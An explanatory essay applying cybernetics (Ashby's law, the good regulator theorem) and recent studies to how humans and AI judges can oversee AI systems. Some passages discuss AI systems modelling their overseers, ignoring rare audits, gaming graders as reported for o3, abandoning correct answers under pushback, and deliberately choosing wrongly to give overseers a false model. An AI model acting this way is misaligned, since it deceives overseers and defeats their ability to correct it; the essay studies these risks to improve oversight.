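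Halting a system loses the work it would have done. The system described earlier chooses a harmful action one time in five, so an overseer who halts everything prevents 20 harmful actions in every hundred but loses 80 useful ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than four times as much damage as a useful action does good. Otherwise the overseer should halt selectively. That takes only two responses, "halt" and "continue", but the overseer also needs some way of telling which actions are harmful.

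Halting also has to be possible in time and leave things in an acceptable state. Rejecting a code change is safe if nobody has merged it yet. But stopping an autopilot in mid-flight, or a program halfway through moving a bank's records, could cause the accident the overseer wanted to prevent. The overseer might then need several ways of stopping, such as handing control to a human pilot or restoring the old records.

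### Which differences count?

An overseer can also manage with few responses when many outcomes are equally acceptable. Ashby gives the example of a mouse escaping from a cat. The mouse may end up in any number of postures, but they all count as survival.

If 6 is the only bad position for the clock hand, the regulator can leave the hand alone in 11 cases and turn it back an hour in the twelfth. Two responses are then enough for 12 disturbances, without any halting.

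A coding model can write an enormous number of programs, but a reviewer whose only job is to keep out flawed code needs just two responses, "accept" and "reject". A reviewer who has to repair the code needs more, because different flaws need different repairs. So the number of responses an overseer needs depends on which differences in the system's behavior matter to whatever the overseer is protecting, as well as on how many things the system can do.

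Choosing between only two responses can still be hard. Deciding whether to accept a code change may require understanding thousands of lines of code. Ashby used his law to reach the related conclusion that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can receive information about.

One of his exercises illustrates this with a general who faces ten enemy divisions. Each division's manoeuvres have a variety of a million bits a day, so the total is 10 million. The general relies on ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter, or 576,000 bits a day between them. If every difference between manoeuvres matters, the general can't fully counter them, however many different orders the general can give.

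### Does human oversight "fail mathematically"?

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply Ashby's law to companies that run many AI agents. They argue that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially as a company adds agents, tools and autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. They conclude that "unaided human oversight fails mathematically, not managerially".

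They first express this as a condition that oversight has to meet:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(O) is the variety of the oversight system and H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating. But this condition always holds. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents and the oversight, which can never be greater than H(O). Even an overseer who approves everything satisfies it, because both sides are then zero. So this can't be the condition that human oversight fails to meet.

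Their second condition is that human variety, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automated triage and summaries, must at least equal the variety of the agents. This condition can fail. For example, if a person has three responses and no tools, and faces 12 kinds of agent behaviour, Ashby's law implies that at least four outcomes will remain, provided that no outcome repeats within a column.

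Telukunta and colleagues' argument also depends on three claims that don't follow from the law: that agent variety grows combinatorially, that human variety is fixed, and that each new kind of behaviour needs its own response. They do limit H(A) to behaviour that needs regulating, but they would then have to show that the variety of this behaviour grows combinatorially too. Their recommended controls include kill switches and circuit breakers that quarantine an agent, and a single response of this kind can deal with many different behaviours.

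Their argument is stronger if they mean only that people can't read everything. A person who spent ten minutes on each code change could check 48 in an eight-hour day, so matching the Codex reviewer's 100,000 outside changes a day would take about 2,100 people. Automated triage, which the CASE proposal recommends, could help with this shortage of time and attention.

Ashby applied the law to society. He argued that a dictator's power to regulate a country was only that of one person, though he added that this still had to be tested.

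*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes a more cautious argument about audits. An audit acts once, whereas AI agents keep choosing new courses of action, so Janssen concludes that a single audit is the wrong kind of mechanism to rely on alone. He describes this as a qualitative application of Ashby's law, not a proof.

Part of his conclusion can be made exact. An audit that finishes before the agents act is like a regulator that responds the same way to every disturbance. If no outcome repeats within a column, there will be as many different outcomes as disturbances. But the audit might lead the company to remove a dangerous permission, which would change the table.

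Janssen's main argument is about missing information and doesn't depend on Ashby's law. He imagines one agent that reads confidential information about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and a basic log records both. There is a breach only if information passed from the first agent to the second. The log doesn't show whether it did, so nobody who reads only the log can be sure whether there was a breach. Giving the overseer more possible responses wouldn't help, because it would still lack the information needed to choose between them.

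An overseer may also have responses that it never uses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. The other three are the ability to set and revise goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts. Its account of variety covers how much power a controller has, how often it can intervene, and whether its decision-making will use that power.

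The entropy version of the law supports this distinction between what a controller can do and what it will do. If a team can approve, halt, restrict or correct a system but always approves, it uses only one of its four responses, and H(R) is zero.

The same applies to the system being overseen. If a system could delete files but never does, that ability adds nothing to H(D). But an overseer who relies on the system never deleting files is predicting what it will do.

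### Reacting to errors or to their causes

Even a regulator with plenty of responses may detect a disturbance too late to use them. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) distinguishes *error-controlled* regulators, which react to a change in the quantity they are protecting, from *cause-controlled* regulators, which react to whatever is about to change that quantity.

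A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. One centre in its brain makes its body generate more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its temperature rises without falling first. According to Conant and Ashby, the error-controlled reflex normally acts only as a reserve.

Error control can never be perfect, because it gets its information from errors. If a thermostat kept the water at exactly the same temperature, its thermometer would show no disturbance to correct. In practice this often doesn't matter, since a small drop in temperature can trigger the heating and prevent a large one. Cause control can in principle be perfect, if the regulator has enough information and suitable responses.

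By inference, an overseer who waits for users to report problems relies on error control. This may work well for minor software bugs, where early reports let engineers prevent more serious trouble, but it is a poor way to prevent a disaster that is not preceded by smaller problems. An overseer who examines each action before it takes effect can use cause control, but still has to recognise which actions will do harm.

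### What does an AI judge need to see?

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how well language models acting as judges recognise faulty work by other language models when important information is missing.

In one example, a user asked how much it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had retrieved three passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the judge could also see the passages, it noticed that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

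Kumar and colleagues call a judge that sees only the output "error-controlled", but whether that label fits depends on what we count as the outcome. If the outcome is harm to the user, a judge that can block a faulty answer before it reaches the user catches the cause in time. The judge's problem is the same as the one with Janssen's log. It can't tell whether a reply of "there isn't enough information" is right, because that depends on passages it can't see.

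The experiments used seven public benchmarks and compared the same judge with and without the material that the output was supposed to respect. The table gives results from three of the benchmarks, and its last three tasks all come from one of them. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of correct items that it leaves alone, so guessing would give 50%.

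| Task | Balanced accuracy without source | Balanced accuracy with source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (range for three judges) | 56.5–58.7% | 77.5–79.5% |
| Checking news summaries | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| Checking answers to questions | 64.5% | 85.2% |
| Checking dialogue | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| Checking summaries of long documents | 68.9% | 70.0% |

In the first row, the best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that results from three models can't show how a far more capable judge would do. A better judge might already have the relevant facts, but it couldn't infer the contents of a private document from an answer that fits two versions of the document equally well.

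The source made the judge 7 to 11 points worse on two sets of translations out of English. The gap for question answering may also exaggerate the value of the source. When the judge saw the answer without the question, its balanced accuracy was 14.5 points higher than when it saw both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own idea of the answer and then reject anything different.

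A judge may need only a small part of the source. In another test, a judge given the most relevant 11% of the text found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, though with slightly more false alarms. Adding the wrong kind of material can make a judge less accurate. With the news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary to the original article reduced balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%. The judge flagged many more correct sentences as errors, perhaps because the human summary didn't mention the same facts.

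### When feedback makes the work worse

The consequences are more serious when a system acts on the judge's reports. Kumar and colleagues gave the reports to language models, asked them to revise their work, and scored the revisions automatically, without the judge. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one revision.

| Feedback | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
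|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For instructions, the "source" was the instruction itself. The uninformed judge's reports led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed, but to break 331 they had met. Models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. In a separate test on 300 responses, three rounds of feedback from the uninformed judge did more damage each time, lowering the share of requirements met from 85.1% to 68.3%.

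Few real judges would be completely unaware of the task. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as might happen if those were in a separate system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. For question answering, the uninformed judge did see the question, and its feedback made the answers worse, but not clearly worse than simply telling the model to revise. For arithmetic, the loss might have been due to chance.

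In a repeat of the experiments with a different model as the judge, feedback without the source again lowered the scores on all three tasks, while feedback with the source raised them. An overseer who automatically passes on an AI judge's criticisms should therefore first check that following them improves the work, because giving no feedback may be better.

Most of the quantitative predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from Ashby's theory failed. They wrote down 83 predictions before running the relevant experiments, but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the numerical standard they had set. Four predictions that used measures such as entropy required correlations of at least 0.15 to 0.30. The actual correlations were between −0.10 and 0.02, partly because most questions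 were already at the top of the entropy scale.

They conclude that the theory helped them decide what to test, but that the findings rest on the measurements. That seems right, because Ashby's law sets a minimum on how varied the outcomes will be under certain assumptions but doesn't predict how accurate a judge will be or how much a model will improve after feedback.

One experiment varied the kind of report the judge could send, which is close to varying its number of responses. On 300 responses to instructions, only telling the model to revise raised the share of requirements met by 5.9 points. Written criticism raised it by the same amount, and a bare score from 1 to 5 raised it by 3.6 points. A list of the requirements the judge marked as missed raised it by only 1.3 points, and the judge wrongly marked about 60% of the requirements the model had met as missed. The perfect list from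 the scoring program raised it by 7.4 points, the most of any report, even though it had less variety than the judge's lists.

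## Must a good overseer contain a model of the system?

Conant and Ashby's paper is known mostly for its title, which claims that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it, but they proved something much weaker. If the title is right, an overseer that can't model an equally capable system can't oversee it well. Conant and Ashby wrote that their theorem made model-building compulsory for designers of regulators, and that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

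### What Conant and Ashby proved

The system is in some state S, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state and makes a response R. The state and the response together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that, among the regulators that make this entropy as low as possible, the simplest always respond to a given state of the system in the same way. The response R is then a function of the state S, written R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

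Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, each a third of the time, and a regulator can turn on a heater, turn on a fan or leave both off.

| Weather | Heater | Both off | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Too cold | Too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | Comfortable | Comfortable |
| Hot | Too hot | Too hot | Comfortable |

One regulator uses the fan in mild and hot weather, but in cold weather it picks at random, with equal odds, between using the heater and leaving both off. The room is comfortable five-sixths of the time and too cold the rest, so the entropy of the room's state is 0.65 bits. If the regulator uses the heater three times in four when it's cold, the entropy falls to 0.41 bits. If it always uses the heater when it's cold, the entropy is zero.

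The general proof works in the same way. If a regulator responds to the same state in different ways, and these responses lead to different outcomes, it can shift probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. That makes the outcome probabilities more unequal, which always lowers their entropy. So a regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state.

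The regulator may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, such as running the fan and leaving both devices off in mild weather. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex and remove it by picking one of the responses. They accept that a regulator that keeps choosing at random is just as successful and isn't a model by their definition.

The word "every" in the original paper's title is therefore wrong even on that paper's own terms, as *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out. In 2016, the mathematician John Baez wrote that he got stuck trying to read the original paper because it didn't clearly state its assumptions and conclusions, so he published his own guess at its main idea.

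### How little the "model" has to contain

The function h can assign the same response to many states. A regulator that uses the heater in cold weather and the fan otherwise is one of the simplest successful regulators in the example, but its response doesn't show whether the weather was mild or hot. It also makes no forecast, because it only reacts to the weather it sees. By the same definition (this is an inference), a code reviewer that always accepts good changes and rejects flawed ones is a two-valued model of the writer.

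The function can even be constant. Suppose a regulator always runs a furnace that makes the room too hot in any weather. Its outcome entropy is zero, so it counts as a successful regulator and a model of the weather, even though the outcome is bad. Conant and Ashby also mentioned the criterion that the outcome should belong to a chosen set of good ones, but they proved the theorem for entropy. An overseer that halts a system whatever the system does would be a "model" of it in the same sense.

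For this reason, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, don't accept a fixed rule for responding as meaningful evidence that an agent models its environment. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that one could make almost any claim, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", but they thought their own definition described a case worth stating.

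The original proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes that assumption, but still measures the regulator's performance by entropy.

Control theory has a related result with more content, called the *internal model principle*. Wonham (2018) states it for a very general class of systems: a controller that works from errors and regulates perfectly must contain an internal model. Imagine a cruise control on a long, steady hill. Once the car is at exactly the right speed there is no error to react to, but the engine still has to supply extra power. The controller therefore needs something inside it, such as a stored number, that keeps the extra power coming. On a road that rose and fell in regular waves, it would need something that produced matching waves. (Regulation is perfect here only once the controller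 has adjusted to a regular disturbance. An unexpected gust of wind would still cause an error.)

The cruise control has to adjust to the slope of the road but needs no other information about it. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues more generally that regulators need to model only the outcomes that matter for the task. That would explain why AI systems can learn to do a task well by trial and error without an explicit model of their environment.

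### Storing information for an unknown task

A regulator needs to know more if it doesn't yet know what its task will be. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used this idea in 2021 to repair the theorem. In his version, the regulator first receives some data, stores part of it and loses the rest. It then learns which task it must do and chooses a response using only what it stored.

An auditor might read a system's logs on Monday, keep a short note, and use it on Tuesday to decide whether to halt the system's next action. Depending on the logs, the chance that the action will be harmful is 10%, 30% or 60%. If a harmful action does four times as much damage as a useful one does good, halting is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 20%. The note then only has to record whether the chance is above 20%, so it needn't distinguish 30% from 60%.

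Now suppose the auditor doesn't learn until Tuesday how large the damage could be. It may be four times the benefit or only one and a half times. If it is one and a half times, halting is worthwhile when the probability of damage is above 40%.

| Chance of harm | Best choice if damage is 4 times the benefit | Best choice if damage is 1.5 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Continue | Continue |
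| 30% | Halt | Continue |
| 60% | Halt | Halt |

No two rows are the same, so the note now has to distinguish all three chances of harm.

Wentworth's general condition is that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best responses to them differ in at least one possible task. A regulator that responds optimally must then store enough information to recover those probabilities. If it also stores as little as possible, what it stores is equivalent to the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states given the data, which is much closer to what people normally mean by a model.

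The requirement to store as little as possible matters because, without it, an auditor with enough disk space could keep the complete logs without analyzing them. The logs would contain the same information, but nobody would yet have turned it into a model.

### What beliefs can an observer attribute to a regulator?

Virgo and colleagues defend the claim that every good regulator has a model by changing what it means to have one. They treat a regulator and its environment as two machines that affect each other step by step. An observer chooses which states of the pair count as good. The regulator succeeds if there is a group of good states that the pair never leaves once inside.

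Take a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25°C. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it's off. A crude sensor reports "low" at 20°C or below, "high" at 24°C or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat turns the heating on at "low" and off at "high", and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts between 20 and 23°C with the heating on, or between 21 and 24°C with it off, one of these two descriptions will be true forever. (Temperatures here are whole degrees.)

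An observer can therefore treat "heating on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23°C, and "heating off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24°C. These beliefs change sensibly as new readings arrive. If the heating is on, the room must be between 21 and 24°C a minute later. If the sensor then reports "high", the room must be at 24°C, and the thermostat switches to "heating off", a belief that includes 24°C. If the sensor instead reports "middle", a careful reasoner could rule out 20°C, but the thermostat stays at "heating on", which still includes it. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information like this, but not to exclude anything that is still possible.

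An observer can provably attribute beliefs about a system to any regulator that successfully controls it, as long as the regulator and the system are both deterministic and time moves in steps. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. They depend on the observer as well as the regulator, so another observer might attribute different ones.

Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without changing its state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes either. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence at every step. Because the theorem covers both, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model.

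This suggests that some oversight works like the doorstop. An overseer can protect files by removing a system's permission to delete them, without tracking anything the system does. But an overseer investigating whether a system leaked a document is in the detective's position.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove that agents with a wide enough range of abilities contain a model in a stronger sense. Their *world model* is an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, will lead to each other state. They assume the following:

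- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the action.
- These probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent doesn't randomise. Its action depends only on its goal and what has happened so far.
- For every goal with up to n steps, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

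A goal can include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". Someone who sets the agent suitable goals and watches its choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method is to offer the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 30% of the time. The robot must choose between button A, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, and button B, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. B is better when k is small and A is better when k is large, so a robot that always chooses correctly switches from B to A when k reaches 30. Anyone who tries different values of k can therefore see, without looking inside the robot, that it acts as if the door opens about 30% of the time.

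A goal with 100 pushes has 201 steps. The first is pressing the button. Each push then adds two steps, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for observing the result. The table shows the largest possible error, in percentage points, for the door that opens 30% of the time.

| Failure rate δ | 100 pushes (n = 201) | 10,000 pushes (n = 20,001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
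| 0.9 | 14.5 | 1.45 |

An agent must contain accurate probabilities even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, provided it achieves that rate on long enough goals. The proof uses only about n goals, so the agent doesn't have to do well on every goal.

The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent whose goals concern only the next state, even if it acts perfectly. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that action is to work. This fits the argument that a regulator need only model what matters for its task.

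An agent can also ignore rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the best choices over 100 pushes would be the same as if it never opened.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

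*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent can only partly see. For agents that randomise, δ must be less than a half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between buttons A and B would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices. The error bound is also looser: with 100 pushes and δ = 0.4, it is 10.9 percentage points for a robot that may randomise and 5.9 for one that doesn't. Randomising therefore makes an agent's knowledge harder to extract, but the agent still needs that knowledge.

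These theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues note, they don't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

### Does a capable system model its overseer?

Richens and colleagues' proof uses goals for an agent acting alone, but a real system's environment may include its overseer. When a coding model submits a flawed change, the probability that it gets merged depends on the reviewer. A coding model that could achieve many long goals involving merged code would have to contain an estimate of that probability. So capable systems will probably tend to model their overseers, even if nobody trains them to. This is an inference from the theorem, but it fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that the behaviour of successive versions of o3 increasingly depended on what the grader supposedly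 preferred.

The model might be quite crude. If the environment's only states are "flawed change submitted", "change rejected" and "change merged", the model needs to include just the rate at which the reviewer misses flaws. That rate gives the correct probability of each verdict without predicting which one the reviewer will reach or representing how the reviewer reasons. If the system's goals depended on the type of flaw, it would need a separate probability for each type.

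The inference could also fail because real oversight breaks the theorem's assumptions. A reviewer who learns from past mistakes doesn't have a fixed probability of missing a flaw. If an overseer can permanently shut a system down, there is a state that no sequence of actions leads out of. A system that gets only one attempt may have little opportunity to learn what triggers the shutdown, although it could read about the triggers.

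Hidden and rare oversight are also harder to model. Cifuentes's extension covers some environments that an agent only partly sees, but a system is unlikely to learn about monitoring that never affects anything it can observe. It may also achieve most of its goals while ignoring an audit that happens once in every thousand tasks. A system that ignores the audit won't try to evade it, which an overseer might welcome, but the audit won't deter it either.

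Overseers may be able to use the theorem themselves. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check plans in environments that people don't understand well. The extracted model should become more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when an overseer is likely to need it most. But the method works only if the agent tries to achieve the goals it is given. A system that deliberately pressed the wrong button would violate the condition on δ, and the overseer would extract a false model.

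### How complex must the overseer be?

The theorem about agents also applies to an overseer that acts as one. An overseer who has to steer a system through many different long projects would need to know how likely the system is to respond in various ways to each instruction. An overseer who only accepts or rejects code changes may not. (Both are inferences.)

The overseer doesn't have to be as complex as the system in either case. Legg's lower bound on size applies to a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs up to a certain length. A regulator only has to distinguish between states that need different responses, as a thermostat does without simulating the weather. Even in Richens and colleagues' theorem, the model covers only the states in the chosen description of the environment. If that description treats a million different programs as "flawed change submitted",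 the model doesn't have to distinguish them.

A more serious gap is that the results don't show what happens when a system reacts to the overseer's model of it. Conant and Ashby assume that the probabilities of the system's states are fixed, or change slowly enough for the regulator to keep up. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment's probabilities never change. Virgo and colleagues' framework can include an environment that reacts to what the regulator does, but their theorem is about regulators that already succeed, so an overseer can't use it to find out whether success is possible against a particular system.

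Dorst's box, which turns on whichever of its two lights was not predicted, is easy to regulate even though nobody can give it a correct prediction. An overseer who wants the green light can get it every time by giving the box the prediction "red". This works because the box responds only to the prediction. A more capable system might work out that the overseer wants green, ignore the prediction and turn on the red light.

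## How well can the behaviour of AI models be predicted today?

Overseers usually predict what an AI model will do from what it has done before. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can guarantee in this way about a situation the model hasn't faced. A forecaster who only needs to be right most of the time may do better, and recent experiments have measured how accurate several kinds of forecast are.

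### What past behaviour leaves open

Bellot and colleagues consider an AI system that has a world model and chooses whatever it expects to give the best average result. An observer can't look inside the system but has a complete record of its choices and their results in a familiar setting, where the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate.

In a new setting, the observer can rule out an action if some other action is better under every world model that fits the record. The system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two actions.

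In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is healthy in 40% of patients. The AI and the observer both know how patients respond:

| Share of all patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, recover | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy blood pressure, don't recover | 20% | 0% |
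| Unhealthy blood pressure, recover | 20% | 20% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, don't recover | 40% | 40% |

Overall, 40% of patients recover with treatment A and 60% with treatment B, so the AI prescribes B. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The drug changes nothing for the patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, so they still contribute 20 percentage points to the recovery rate under A and 40 under B. But the record doesn't show how the other 60% of patients do on the drug, so the AI could believe that none of them will recover, or that all of them will. The recovery rate it expects is therefore somewhere between 20% and 80% for A, and between 40% and 100% for B.

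These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the record equally well. An AI with the first expects recovery rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, so it chooses B. An AI with the second expects 80% for A and 40% for B, so it chooses A.

Prediction becomes easier when the new setting is more like the old one. Let p be the share of patients who had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and suppose as before that half of them recover with A and all of them with B. The AI must expect a recovery rate of at least p from B, and at most p/2 + (1 − p) from A. It is certain to choose B if

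p > p/2 + (1 − p),

which means p > 2/3. If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, for example, the AI would expect at least 90% to recover with B and at most 55% with A.

Some things remain out of reach however much the observer has seen. If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action. Nor can the observer tell whether the AI believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Any record fits an AI that believes its decisions are perfectly fair, and any record also fits an AI that believes they are far from fair. (The AI's beliefs about the harm it causes are easier to pin down, at least approximately.)

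The observer also needs to know something about the AI's goal. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows a recovery. In the example, the AI could then rate B up to 64 points worse than A, instead of 40. If the observer assumes nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the doctors' measure, the observer can't use the record to predict the AI's choice in the new setting.

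These limits are worst cases. A doctor who assumed that the AI had learned ordinary medicine could probably guess what it believed about the drug. The limits also don't apply to an observer who can examine the AI's internals or test a copy in the new setting.

The example also applies to the overseer mentioned earlier who always monitors a system, although Bellot and colleagues don't discuss oversight. If healthy blood pressure stands for the absence of monitoring, p is zero and both ranges run from 0% to 100%.

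### Can a model predict itself?

One way to predict a model's behaviour beyond its record is to ask the model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt. For example, a model might be shown the start of a number sequence and asked whether the next number it would give would be even or odd. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained a different model on the same examples to predict the first one, and tested both on kinds of task that neither had seen in training.

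| Model whose answers were the target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the difference. Even with more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o predicted Llama less well than Llama predicted itself. Further training on another model's answers changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

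Binder and colleagues concluded that the models were introspecting, perhaps by working out an answer internally and then identifying the property they were asked about. That would explain why the models failed with longer outputs. For instance, they couldn't predict the length of their own responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

It matters more to an overseer whether a model would drop an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and the models had no advantage in predicting this about themselves either. Llama was 74.5% accurate about itself, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama.

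Later work offers a simpler explanation for a self-prediction advantage, which is that no other model is as similar to the model being predicted. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares what models state about language with the probabilities they assign to strings of text. The more alike two models are, the more closely one's statements match the other's probabilities. A model's statements match its own probabilities no more closely than this similarity would explain. For example, two models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training match each other well.

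Binder and colleagues used pairs of clearly different models, so their comparison can't separate introspection from similarity. This may not matter much to an overseer choosing a predictor, because with either explanation, a copy of the system should predict it better than an unrelated model of equal ability. However, a copy may also share the system's mistakes.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when they had been asked for a factual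 one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than chance.

Some evidence suggests that models have real access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added it to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything. When the pattern stood for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an idea related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything it could have inferred this from.

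Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models Lindsey tested, managed this about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", but thinks it may improve as models do. Even a model that was perfect at detecting what is happening now could still be unable to predict what it would do in a situation it had never encountered.

### What models' descriptions of themselves are worth

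An overseer is more likely to ask how often a model would lie under pressure than whether its next number would be even. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with how they behaved on nine public evaluations. The study tested nine models, and ran the three most advanced both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

One evaluation measured how often Llama 3.3 70B abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate varied between school subjects such as law and physics. When asked to forecast its own rate for each subject, the model answered 0% every time, so its forecasts did not show where it was more likely to give in. When it saw the exact questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with its real rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average rates of other models, which can be measured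 without asking Llama any questions, correlated more strongly with Llama's real rates, at 0.37.

The table gives the average correlations across all the evaluations and models.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with real behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
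| The model's view of itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's view of it, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's view of itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text how AI assistants typically behave, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. The most advanced models weren't measurably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

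The models described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower. Blandfort and Pawar therefore advise against treating a model's "I would not" as reassurance.

The figure of 0.53 for other models' behaviour covers correlations that varied widely. The correlation was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, where models tend to behave alike. It was lowest, at −0.09, for one of the two evaluations of whether agents follow policies. Almost all the predictable variation there was specific to the individual model, so this is where an overseer would most need to know about the particular system. None of the fifteen forecasting methods did better than 0.24 on that evaluation.

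Blandfort and Pawar found that training four models on records of their own behaviour made them better at the kind of self-prediction they had practised. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their new forecasts partly described their behaviour before training. The traffic office in the earlier example had the same problem, because its forecasts changed the traffic.

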